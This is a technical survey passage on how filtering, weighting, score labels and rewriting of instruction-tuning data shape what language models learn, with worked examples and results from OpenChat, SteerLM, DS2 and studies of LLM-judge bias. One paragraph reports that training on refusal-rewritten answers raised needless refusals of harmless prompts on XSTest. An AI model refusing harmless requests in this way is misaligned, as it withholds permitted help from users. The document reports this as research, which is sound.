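Few studies cleanly compare filtering plus weighting with filtering alone on language models. *Filter-then-Weight* (Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2026) comes close. At each training step, its method picks a few useful examples and weights them so that the combined step points as nearly as possible towards a target task. On TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 48.9 with filtering and weights, against 47.2 with filtering alone. The standard deviations across repeated runs were 1.7 and 2.6, so the gain is within the noise. The two versions may also differ in more than the weights, because the filter-only figures are identical, to the second decimal, to those the paper gives for LESS, the influence method, which rates each example separately. Even a clearer result would be only weak evidence about weighting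 by quality, because these weights measure relevance to a task.

OpenChat, a 13-billion-parameter assistant, offers a more direct test. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenChat*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, some 6,000 with GPT-4 and the rest with the weaker GPT-3.5. They gave the GPT-4 conversations a weight of 1 and the others 0.1. They also marked each conversation with its source, by wording the speaker names differently for the two models, and used the GPT-4 wording whenever the finished assistant answered a question. Removing one part at a time gave these average win rates over three chat benchmarks:

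| Training method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Weights and source labels | 77.3% |
| Source labels only | 74.0% |
| GPT-4 conversations only (a cut-off) | 64.5% |
| Weights only | 60.5% |
| All conversations, no weights or labels | 52.7% |

Weights alone did better than plain fine-tuning but worse than the cut-off, possibly because the weaker source still had too much influence. At a weight of 0.1, the 64,000 GPT-3.5 conversations count as 6,400, slightly more than the 6,000 from GPT-4, so over half of the weighted training data still came from GPT-3.5. A weight of 0.01 would have behaved much like the cut-off, so the comparison tests one particular weight and not weighting in general. The results also differed across the three benchmarks. Weights won on MT-bench by 38.1 to 33.4 but lost on Vicuna-bench, which has only 80 prompts, by 64.4 to 84.4. GPT-4 was the judge on both and may have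 favored answers in its own style.

The evidence for choosing between a weight and a cut-off is limited to one early experiment with a single weight and one recent result within its error bars. The table gives much clearer evidence about labels.

### Labelling examples with their scores

A label is added to the prompt and does not change the loss. The model learns to predict an answer from the question and the label together, so it can learn from weak answers without learning to produce them when asked for strong ones. When Wang, Cheng and colleagues prompted the trained model with the GPT-3.5 wording, its performance dropped substantially, which confirms that it had learned to distinguish the two sources.

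Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, used finer labels. They took seven of the ratings that volunteers had given OpenAssistant's answers, among them quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and rescaled each to a whole number from 0 to 9. Then they trained a model to predict these numbers, which let them label other datasets and smooth out differences between strict and lenient volunteers. Finally, they fine-tuned a 43-billion-parameter model with the labels v as part of its input:

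loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

When using the model, they requested scores of 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for every other attribute. With a scheme like this, the forum joke about stale bread could stay in the pool with a high humour score and a low helpfulness score.

GPT-4 graded the answers, and Dong and colleagues expressed each model's total as a percentage of ChatGPT's. Fine-tuning on all the OpenAssistant data without labels gave 79.7%. Adding the volunteers' labels raised this to 96.2%. Restricting the labelled data to the 3,400 examples with the highest quality rating gave 98.1%, so a cut-off still helped slightly. Replacing the volunteers' labels with predicted ones raised the score to 102.7%. They didn't try the 3,400 best examples without labels, so we can't tell how much of the gain a cut-off alone would have given. GPT-4 also tends to prefer long answers, and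 SteerLM's averaged 1,906 characters to ChatGPT's 1,193.

This loss does not guarantee that the model's replies will match the requested score. When Dong and colleagues raised the requested toxicity from 0 to 9 on provocative prompts, the average toxicity of the replies, measured by a separate classifier, rose only from 0.063 to 0.104. *HelpSteer2* (2024) addresses this weakness with a revised version of SteerLM, in which the trained model writes several answers to each prompt and a second round of training moves it towards those that fit the requested values. SteerLM's labels remain a standard point of comparison, and *Steerable by Design* (2026) includes a baseline that puts a list of attributes and levels before the prompt in the same style.

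### Rewriting the low scorers

Some developers repair poor examples instead of discarding them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, started with about 300,000 examples and had GPT-4o-mini rate each from 0 to 5 for rarity, complexity and informativeness. After correcting ratings that disagreed with those of similar examples, they took the 123,786 that scored 0 to 2 as raw material. They left out code, tables and anything else whose meaning depends on its layout.

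The method merges examples as well as correcting bad answers. It groups similar examples and picks a few to represent each group. GPT-4o-mini then combines the chosen examples, within a group or across groups, into a new question and answer. A further prompt checks whether the result keeps the key terms and has a clear question, enough context and a direct answer. Each kind of failure triggers a prewritten repair instruction, with at most two retries. A second cycle then refines only the answer. This process produced 54,888 new examples.

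Yang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on them and averaged the results over five benchmarks:

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Low scorers, unchanged | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Low scorers, each rewritten separately | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| Low scorers, merged and repaired | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| High scorers only (3 to 5) | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| All of the data | 48.7 | 56.8 |

Rewriting examples one at a time barely helped, but training on the output of the full procedure beat even training on the high-scoring examples. Its lead over training on all of the data is small for Llama, at 0.6 points, and is based on two training runs per model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that merging changes the mix of topics and tasks, so better quality may not explain the gains.

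Their own inspection of the new data gives reason to doubt that it does. Of 30 merged examples they checked by hand against the originals, 28 had a clear question, but only 18 had a faithful and consistent answer, and 14 met every criterion.

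## What does a model trained on weighted examples learn to imitate?

Weighting changes the mixture of demonstrators that a model copies, and simple arithmetic gives the new mixture. Take one prompt x. Let q(y | x) be the share of answer y among all the answers to x in the data, and let w(x, y) be that answer's weight. The average loss on the prompt is

loss(x) = Σ q(y | x) · w(x, y) · (− log p(y | x))

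where the sum runs over the answers y, and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives each one. Let W(x) be the prompt's average weight, which is the sum of q(y | x) · w(x, y) over its answers. Dividing by W(x) turns the products of share and weight into numbers that add up to 1:

t(y | x) = q(y | x) · w(x, y) / W(x)

These numbers form a new distribution of answers, the induced target. Putting t into the loss gives

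loss(x) = W(x) · Σ t(y | x) · (− log p(y | x)) = W(x) · [ KL(t ‖ p) + H(t) ]

KL(t ‖ p) is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here from the target to the model. H(t) is the entropy of t, which measures its spread. Training can't change H(t), so it can lower the loss only by moving the model towards t.

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove this identity in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer.) They use the identity to compare methods that all minimise a weighted loss but push the model towards different answers.

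The ratios between the weights within a prompt determine how the target divides its probability among that prompt's answers. The average weight, W(x), determines how much the prompt counts relative to other prompts. Multiplying every weight on a prompt by ten leaves its target unchanged but makes the prompt count ten times as much. This assumes the loss is summed over tokens. Averaging it over each answer's tokens would shift the target towards short answers.

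Suppose a pool holds many answers to one prompt. 60% are passable and score 3, 30% are good and score 4, and 10% are excellent and score 5. Four ways of weighting them give four targets:

| Weight | Passable | Good | Excellent | Average weight W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 1) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 |
| The score itself | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 3.5 |
| e to the power of the score | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 43.3 |
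| Cut-off: 1 for scores of 4 or more, else 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

Multiplying the loss by the raw score has very little effect, because a 5 weighs only 1.67 times as much as a 3. A cut-off removes the passable answers but leaves the good ones three times as common as the excellent ones, as they were in the data. Only the exponential weights make excellent answers more common than passable ones without removing any examples.

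These results also depend on how the scale is numbered. If the same judge counted from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the scores would be 2, 3 and 4, and raw weighting would give 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. The exponential target would not change, because subtracting 1 from every score divides all the weights by the same number. Doubling every score leaves the raw-weighted target unchanged but changes the exponential one to 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. For this reason developers divide scores by a temperature β before exponentiating. The table uses β = 1, and doubling the scores is the same as setting β to 0.5.

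The last column matters when there is a second prompt. If every answer to that prompt scores 5, its average weight is 5 under raw scoring and 148 under exponential scoring, so it counts 1.4 times as much as the mixed prompt under raw scoring and 3.4 times as much under exponential scoring. Answers to easy prompts tend to get high grades, so a developer who meant only to favour good answers may train mostly on easy questions. Dividing each weight by its prompt's average removes this effect without changing the target.

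### When a prompt has only one answer

Most instruction data has a single answer per prompt. When the weighted shares are rescaled to sum to 1, that answer's share in the target is 1, whatever its weight. Suppose the only answer to "Why does bread go stale?" wrongly says that it dries out, and a judge's score gives the answer a weight of 0.1. The target for that prompt is still the wrong answer, with probability 1. The low weight makes the prompt count for less in training, but it can't teach the model a better answer, because the data doesn't contain one.

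*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* is a clear example of weighting that only changes how much each prompt counts. The weight falls as the model's success rate on a prompt rises, which shrinks the training step on the reference answer without changing its direction.

When each question has only one answer, the weights still change what a model says, but only through generalisation. Suppose the data has 1,000 cookery questions, 600 answered in plain sentences and 400 under headings, and the answers with headings get three times the weight. If nothing in a question indicates the format of its answer, the model can only learn an overall rate of headings for cookery questions. The weights raise that rate from 40% to 67% (1,200 out of 1,800). But if the questions whose answers have headings all ask for a "detailed" answer, a capable model can learn to use headings whenever it sees that word, and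 the weights then no longer affect the format.

Weights matter most when a model cannot fit every example well. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the textbook case of fitting a straight line to points on a curve. The line cannot pass through all the points, and the weights determine which ones it fits most closely.

The weights also change the mix of topics. For example, the filter behind AlpaGasus removed most of the coding examples. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) separates weights on individual samples from weights on whole domains. With one answer per prompt, the two differ less than they seem to, because both change how much each kind of prompt counts.

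### What a confidence means and a grade doesn't

In imitation learning, Wu and colleagues define their weights so that the induced target is a particular demonstrator. Let r be an example's confidence, the probability that it came from the optimal demonstrator, and α the fraction of the data which that demonstrator produced. Bayes' rule then gives

share of an example under the optimal demonstrator = r · (its share in the mixed data) / α

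This has the same form as the induced target, with r as the weight and α as the average weight. Weighting by confidence therefore recovers the optimal demonstrator's distribution exactly, and the mean confidence is an estimate of α.

Suppose passable, good and excellent answers make up 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the pool and have confidences of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying each share by its confidence gives 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09, which add up to 0.3, so the optimal demonstrator wrote 30% of the pool. Dividing each product by 0.3 gives the target distribution of 0.2 passable, 0.5 good and 0.3 excellent. The optimal demonstrator therefore gives a passable answer one time in five, and the model is trained to do the same.

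Grades of 3, 4 and 5 are not probabilities that the optimal demonstrator wrote an answer. Dividing them by 5 gives 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, which look like probabilities but lead to the same target as the raw grades. Read as confidences, they would mean that the optimal demonstrator wrote 60% of the passable answers and 70% of the whole pool. A judge that gives a 3 isn't claiming this. Confidences can also be checked in a way that grades can't, because 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 should come from the optimal demonstrator.

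Confidence also depends on the other demonstrators in the pool, because it compares how often good and bad demonstrators give the same answer. If careful and careless demonstrators all answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the answer doesn't help identify which kind wrote it. Its confidence is just α, or 0.3 in the example, although any judge grading the answer itself would give it full marks.

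Wu and colleagues have confidences for only a small part of their data, so they train a classifier to predict the rest. They use only losses that let the classifier's outputs be converted into probabilities, which includes the logistic loss but not the hinge loss. The scorers that developers use on instruction data mostly learn from grades or from preferences between pairs of answers, so their outputs are not probabilities of this kind. A developer could get closer by having experts mark which answers in a sample they would have been willing to give, and then fitting a curve from grade to probability. This works for arithmetic, but it is harder to say who the optimal writer of a condolence letter would be.

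Zhang and colleagues define the best confidence as whatever reweighting of the demonstrations leads to the highest-performing learner, rather than as a probability. Their algorithm first makes a trial update of the learner with the current weights. It then adjusts the weights to reduce a second loss, which measures the learner against a few demonstrations ranked by quality, and updates the learner again with the adjusted weights. The data doesn't need to include any optimal demonstrations.

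Like Wu and colleagues, they give each step (a state and the action taken there) its own confidence, so a learner can keep the useful steps of a failed attempt. Quality scores for instruction data usually cover a whole answer, so three sound paragraphs and a false one in the same answer all get the same weight.

### Maximising reward while staying close to a reference model

Many developers would describe their goal differently. They want answers that score highly from a model that hasn't drifted too far from one they already trust. Reinforcement learning often writes this as an objective to maximise:

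average score of the model's answers − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p_ref is the reference model, usually the model before this stage of training, and β is the price of departing from it. Shu and colleagues show that the best distribution for each prompt is

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where r is the score and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows from rewriting the objective as β · log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p*), which is largest when p equals p*.

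Weighted training induces the target p* when the answers are sampled from the reference model and the weights are e^(r/β). Under those two conditions, fine-tuning on a stored set of scored answers has the same target as reinforcement learning with the penalty.

To see what each weighting gives up, suppose the reference model itself produced the three kinds of answer in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and set β = 1:

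| Target | Average score | KL from the reference model | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, unchanged | 3.50 | 0 | 3.50 |
| Weighted by the score | 3.63 | 0.02 | 3.61 |
| Weighted by e to the power of the score | 4.06 | 0.30 | 3.77 |
| Cut-off at 4 | 4.25 | 0.92 | 3.33 |
| Excellent answers only | 5.00 | 2.30 | 2.70 |

At this penalty, the cut-off does worse than the unchanged model. At β = 0.5 it reaches 3.79, which easily beats the unchanged model but falls short of the 4.06 reached by the exponential weights for that β. Whether a hard cut-off is too aggressive therefore depends on how much the developer cares about staying close to the reference model, which can't be determined from the scores.

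Instruction data rarely meets the condition that the answers come from the reference model, because people or other models wrote them. Shu and colleagues show that the weights then need an extra factor, p_ref(y | x) / q(y | x), to correct for the difference in source. Nobody can compute this factor for a volunteer's letter, since nobody knows how likely the volunteer was to write it. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) starts from the same optimum, derives exponential weights from it, and approximates Z by normalising within each training batch. But it trains on a fixed dataset, so, as Shu and colleagues point out, its target is the distribution of answers in that dataset reweighted by score, rather than the reference model reweighted by score. This target is not the optimum of the penalised objective, though a developer may still want it, especially if the people or models that wrote the dataset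 write better than the model being trained.

Weighting by the raw reward has its own justification, known as reward-weighted regression. The model's average reward can be written as an average over the data of r · u, where u = p(y | x) / q(y | x). For any positive number, u is at least 1 + log u. So if rewards are never negative,

average reward of the model ≥ average over the data of r · (1 + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x))

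Only the term r · log p depends on the model, and maximising its average is fine-tuning with the reward r as the weight. Raw-reward weighting therefore raises a lower bound on the reward. This bound is exact only when the model equals the policy that produced the data, and it gets looser as the model moves away from that policy. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) builds a training method for conversations on this bound. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* treats plain fine-tuning as the special case in which the demonstrated answer earns 1 and every other answer earns 0.

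Shu and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, checked them automatically, and compared fine-tuning on the same stored answers with raw rewards and with exponential weights normalised for each prompt. On GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.2% with raw rewards and to 90.7% with exponential weights. On the harder MATH benchmark, it rose from 55.8% to 58.4% and 62.0%, respectively. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that generates new answers during training, reached 90.0% on GSM8K and 61.4% on MATH, but it took 45 hours on GSM8K, compared with about 7 for either weighted method.

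Each result comes from a single run, and the theory doesn't clearly predict the gain in accuracy. If the checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, raw rewards put all the target probability on correct answers, while exponential weights leave some on wrong ones. The gain may instead come from the average weight per prompt. With raw rewards, a problem the model solves once in eight attempts counts an eighth as much as one it always solves, so hard problems have little influence. Normalising gives both problems the same weight. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that their runs don't separate the effects of the exponential and the normalisation.

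### Missing answers and shrinking samples

An answer that never appears in the data has a share of 0, whatever the weights. If the reference model solves a problem once in a hundred tries and a developer samples eight answers, the chance that none is correct is 92%. If none is, all eight wrong answers have a weight of 1 after normalisation, and the model trains on them as ordinary demonstrations. Training for longer only fits those eight answers more closely. The model can still produce answers that weren't in the data, since it generalises from other prompts, but the weights on this prompt don't steer it towards them.

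Sampling again from the improved model can help. Shu and colleagues show that K rounds of exponential weighting at temperature β, each with fresh samples, lead in theory to the same distribution as one round at β/K. But later rounds sample from a better model, so their samples are more likely to include rare correct answers. On GSM8K, the repeated version reached 91.7%, one percentage point above the single round, though the comparison didn't hold the total amount of training and sampling fixed. More rounds can't help with a problem that the initial model has no chance of solving.

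Sharper weights also make the training set smaller in practice. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted examples would be worth as much as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

For 1,000 answers in the proportions of the example, weighting by the score gives an effective size of 965. Exponential weights with β = 1 give 561. With β = 0.5 they give 217, because most of the total weight then falls on the 100 excellent answers. The cut-off gives 400. As β approaches zero, the effective size under exponential weights falls toward 100.

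Weighting greatly reduces the effective sample size when good answers are rare. Shu and colleagues show that if a fraction p of the reference model's answers are correct and the target is to be correct 90% of the time, the effective sample size is at most p/0.81 of the actual one. With p = 1%, 800 sampled answers have an effective sample size below ten.

Weights that depend on the model itself, such as those of Dynamic Fine-Tuning, can concentrate further as training goes on. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes a feedback loop in which probable answers get more weight, which makes them more probable still, until the model is learning from a shrinking part of its data. The remedy it proposes is a penalty for moving away from the original model. The paper reports results for Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 medical questions, and for Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 10,000 maths problems:

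| Training method | Medical tests, average | Maths tests, average |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.4 | 16.7 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 29.2 | 27.8 |
| With the penalty added | 42.0 | 28.8 |

The same weighting hurt the medical model but helped the maths model a great deal. Whether concentration is harmful therefore depends on whether the answers to which the model already assigns high probability are the ones worth learning from.

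### When the network fits every example

Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting examples can fade with long training. They trained neural networks to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, weighting one class more heavily than the other by factors of up to 256 in either direction. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the networks answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the answers. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test photos, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%). Deliberately mislabelling 5% of the training photos didn't change the result.

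The same pattern appeared in text when BERT, an early language model, was fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the most extreme weights, the model's answers took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, compared with the three or four passes normally used to fine-tune BERT. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

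Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weights can lose their effect, using a simple classifier that draws a line between two groups of points. If some line separates the groups perfectly, long training with the usual loss settles on the line farthest from the nearest points on both sides. Giving a point a weight of 3 is like placing three copies of it in the same spot, which doesn't move that line. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account that extends to deep networks. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the loss, which falls off exponentially once an example is on the right side. With a loss that falls off more slowly, weights kept their effect, and test accuracy on image data rose by up to 9% over weighted training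 with the usual loss.

The induced-target identity leads to the same conclusion for language models. With one answer per prompt, a large enough model can give every answer a probability close to 1. KL(t ‖ p) is then close to zero on every prompt, so weighting the prompts differently makes little difference. Several different answers to the same prompt can't all have probabilities close to 1, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. A model that fits the three-answer example perfectly under exponential weights still gives the answers probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, however long it trains. So scoring several answers per prompt gives weights a lasting effect that scoring single answers doesn't.

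Fine-tuning usually stops long before a model has memorised its data, so the weights still matter. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also notes this for training with a limited number of steps. But in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing examples from one class had a lasting effect on the network's answers, while weighting them down did not. A bad answer with a weight of 0.01 will have little influence at first, but the model will learn it if training goes on long enough, whereas a filter would remove it from the data.

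Larger models may also need less protection from bad data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) pretrained models of different sizes on a 670-million-token sample of web text, either unfiltered or after one of five standard filters. At 15 million parameters, the models trained on unfiltered text showed no sign of catching up with most of the filtered ones. At 330 million or more, with enough training, they beat the models trained on text from any of the five filters. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order, and Mohri and colleagues suggest that bigger models are better at telling such junk apart from real text. These results come from pretraining, where a document usually shows what kind of text it is. A fine-tuning prompt often gives no hint whether a careful or a careless answer follows, unless the developer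 adds a label, as OpenChat did.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested weights directly in fine-tuning. They used influence functions, which estimate how a small change in an example's weight would change the trained model's behaviour. For each of four open-weight models, they picked the 2.5% of examples that should most strengthen, or most weaken, the model's habit of declining unanswerable questions. Doubling the weight of these examples or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights showed no consistent trend. Replacing the answers to the same prompts had a much stronger effect, which was also larger than the effect of replacing the answers to randomly chosen prompts.

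The same experiment was repeated on refusals of harmful requests with a 7-billion-parameter model. On HarmBench, a set of such requests where a higher score is safer, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.841. Doubling the weight of the examples that should have strengthened refusal gave 0.816, and deleting them gave 0.825. Rewriting their answers as refusals gave 0.859, and rewriting them as compliant answers gave 0.416. However, the refusals also lowered the score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless prompts, from 0.516 to 0.252.

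This is what the identity predicts for data with one answer per prompt. Rewriting an answer replaces the target for that prompt, while doubling the answer's weight only makes the prompt count twice. Doubling the weight of 2.5% of the data raises its share of the total weight to 4.9%, so the experiment doesn't rule out stronger effects from weights applied across a whole dataset, as quality scores are.

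## What happens when the scores are wrong?

Filtering or weighting can improve a model only to the extent that the scores track quality, and judges make two kinds of mistakes. Random error makes scores inconsistent, so a judge might give the same answer a 4 today and a 3 tomorrow. Bias shifts scores in a consistent direction, as when a judge adds half a point to any answer that sounds confident. Both can reduce the model's quality by the same amount, but only bias teaches it something unwanted.

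### Noise and bias in a simple model

Suppose the true quality of an answer, Q, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) across a large pool, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is S = Q + E, where the error E is also normal and is independent of Q. The developer keeps the top 10% of answers by score. On a bell curve, the top 10% begins 1.282 standard deviations above the mean, and its average is the height of the curve at that point divided by the share kept:

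0.1755 / 0.10 = 1.755

So the selected answers score 1.755 standard deviations above the pool's average. Their true quality rises in proportion to ρ, the correlation between score and quality:

rise in quality = 1.755 · ρ

A perfect judge raises quality by the full 1.755. If the judge's errors vary as much as quality does, ρ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and quality rises by 1.24.

The error in the score could instead come from a trait B that the judge can see in the text, such as a confident tone, so that S = Q + B. If B is normally distributed, as variable as quality and unrelated to it, the correlation between score and quality is still 0.71, and quality still rises by 1.24 standard deviations. But B also rises by 1.24 standard deviations, because Q and B enter the formula in the same way.

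The answers selected using the noisy judge's scores benefited from random errors in their favor, which also average 1.24. Those errors don't correspond to anything in the text, so a model trained on the answers can't learn them. But the model will learn the tone along with the quality, because the tone is in the text.

Stricter selection makes this worse. The table also includes a cruder case, where half of the answers in the pool open by complimenting the question. The judge scores quality perfectly but adds one standard deviation to the score of any answer that opens this way.

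| Share of the pool kept | Rise in quality (noise or equal-weight trait) | Rise in the trait | Selected answers that open with a compliment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 69% |
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.24 | 87% |
| 1% | 1.88 | 1.88 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 2.38 | 97% |

A developer who always selects a fixed number of examples can make selection stricter by accident when the pool grows. Choosing 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 keeps the top 10%, but choosing them from a million keeps the top 1%. If the scores favor compliments as well as good answers, the larger pool brings more of both.

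Averaging several judges' scores reduces noise but leaves any bias the judges share. Suppose a score is the sum of quality, an irrelevant trait the judges favor, and noise, all independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Keeping the top 10% of examples by one judge's score raises average quality and the average level of the trait by 1.01 standard deviations each. Averaging many judges with the same bias cancels the noise, and both then rise by 1.24.

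Unlike a cut-off, weights of the form e^S leave the average quality of the weighted data unchanged when the scores contain independent noise. The noise multiplies each weight by a random factor, and these factors average out over many examples. It does shrink the effective sample size, to 37% of its former value if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Errors that depend on a trait of the text don't average out. If they also have a standard deviation of 1, the weights raise the average level of that trait by one standard deviation, in the same way that they raise quality.

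These figures depend on the assumptions. If the trait's correlation with quality is 0.5, the top 10% gains 1.52 in quality instead of 1.24, and if the correlation is −0.5, the gain falls to 0.88. The assumption of normality matters most at the extremes. Real judges use only a few whole-number grades, and a few of their errors can be very large. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers deserve the top grade and get it, but the judge also mistakenly gives it to 2% of the rest, or about 20 answers. About two thirds of the top-graded answers are then mistakes, and a stricter cut-off cannot remove them.

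### How far judges agree with people and with each other

Most measurements of judges concern answers from finished models, though grading those is much the same task as grading training examples. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes a test in which researchers labelled 540 answers for faithfulness to the data behind them, then adjusted a grading prompt until DeepSeek's grades came closer to their own. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. DeepSeek reached 0.555 on those answers but only 0.350 on 108 new ones, while Kimi K3 stayed at 0.71. If kappa is treated as a correlation, which is only roughly right, selecting the top 10% would raise quality by 0.61 standard deviations with DeepSeek, based on its kappa for the new answers, and by 1.25 with Kimi K3.

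Both judges also graded fluency more strictly than people did, by 0.50 and 0.72 points on average. Their strictness varied by language, so it can change which examples are selected, whereas a constant penalty would leave the ranking unchanged. If a judge marks one of two equally common languages down by half a standard deviation, that language makes up about 29% of the top tenth instead of 50%.

*DKL* (2026) reports that a judge matched human labels about 97% of the time on answers that drew on a retrieved text and about 84% on answers from the model's memory, where people also agreed with each other less. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a Qwen3.5 judge matched human verdicts on 80.9% of 100 outputs. GPT-5.4 matched the Qwen judge only 73.4% of the time, so switching judges can change the data more than the human comparison suggests.

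Agreement rates don't show whether a judge's errors are random or biased, but examining the disagreements can. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found 176 cases in which people scored an answer 1 for following its instruction and the judge scored it 2. Most of these answers had the same fault. When told to "explain a belief", for instance, the model defined the word "belief". A filter using this judge would keep such answers, and the fine-tuned model would learn to restate prompts.

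*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for such faults automatically. One model rewrites the wrong answer in a pair to add a trait, such as novelty, and the trait counts as a bias if the judge then picks the wrong answer more often. The rewriting raised the average error rate of seven open-weight judges by 6.9 percentage points. Lai and colleagues then collected 1,178 rewritten pairs that had misled Qwen3-32B whichever answer came first. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of them and Doubao-Seed-1.6, a ByteDance model, in 20.4%. These pairs were selected to be hard, so neither figure is an ordinary error rate. But guessing would produce only 50% errors, so something in the rewritten answers led GPT-4o to prefer them, as it had Qwen3-32B, a model from another company, and averaging the two judges' scores would not have helped.

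*Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison for instruction data. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B graded 300,000 examples from five public datasets for rarity, complexity and informativeness, on a scale compressed to 0–5. Llama and Mistral gave most examples a 3, while GPT-4o-mini spread its grades more widely. But even GPT-4o-mini was erratic, giving a 4, a 3 and a 1 to three nearly identical answers to requests for three applications of artificial intelligence.

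Scores computed without a judge can also fail to detect bad data. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) corrupted instruction data by shuffling the labels, mismatching the content or changing only the format. They then tested two statistics, proposed by other researchers as measures of quality, that summarise the shape of a training gradient. Across three models, the probability that a statistic ranked clean data above corrupted data was between 0.40 and 0.59, where chance is 0.50. A score based on the gradient's direction reached 0.79 on one model, but it was mostly detecting the changed format. The data's similarity to its own task was 0.978 when clean, 0.971 with shuffled labels and 0.365 when only the format differed.

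### Correcting grades without knowing the right ones

Pang and colleagues had no human grades for their pool, but their method, DS2, estimates how often each judge errs from the judge's grades alone. It describes the errors with a score transition matrix:

T(i, j) = probability that the judge gives grade j when the true grade is i

With six grades, this is a six-by-six table. A judge that never erred would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

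To estimate the matrix, DS2 turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and finds its two nearest neighbours. It assumes that all three share the same true grade and that the judge errs on each independently. Suppose there are only two grades, pass and fail. 30% of the answers deserve to pass, but the judge wrongly passes 10% of the bad ones and wrongly fails 20% of the good ones. Then

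one example passes: 0.7 · 0.1 + 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.31

an example and one neighbour both pass: 0.7 · 0.1² + 0.3 · 0.8² = 0.199

all three pass: 0.7 · 0.1³ + 0.3 · 0.8³ = 0.154

A developer can count the results on the right but doesn't know the 30%, 10% and 20%. Three equations are enough to find these three values, provided the judge does better than chance. The same approach works for six grades with more equations.

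In this example, 0.31 of the data passed, including 0.07 that should have failed, so 23% of the passing examples were graded wrongly. DS2 would take the 23% of passing examples whose grades agree least with their neighbours' and regrade them to match those neighbours. On real data this tends to lower rare 5s to the common 3, so Pang and colleagues added a factor that limits how many grades change.

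They then chose 10,000 examples by corrected grade, using distance from other examples to break ties, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks and the share of examples whose grades differed from their neighbours' by at most one point on average.

| Judge | Close to neighbours' grades, before and after correction | Benchmark average, before and after correction |
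|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0%, 82.5% | 60.2, 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3%, 78.8% | 59.2, 60.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2%, 80.5% | 60.7, 61.1 |

The random baseline scored 57.4, and training on all 300,000 examples gave 57.7. The middle column is weak evidence that the corrected grades are more accurate, because DS2 moves each example's grade towards those of its neighbours.

The benchmark gains are small but fairly consistent. Pang and colleagues also applied the correction to AlpaGasus and DEITA, and repeated everything training Mistral 7B. Across the resulting 18 comparisons, the average rose in 15, fell in two and stayed the same in one, with a mean gain of 0.7 points. One of the five benchmarks used only 200 maths questions, so chance alone can move its score by three or four points.

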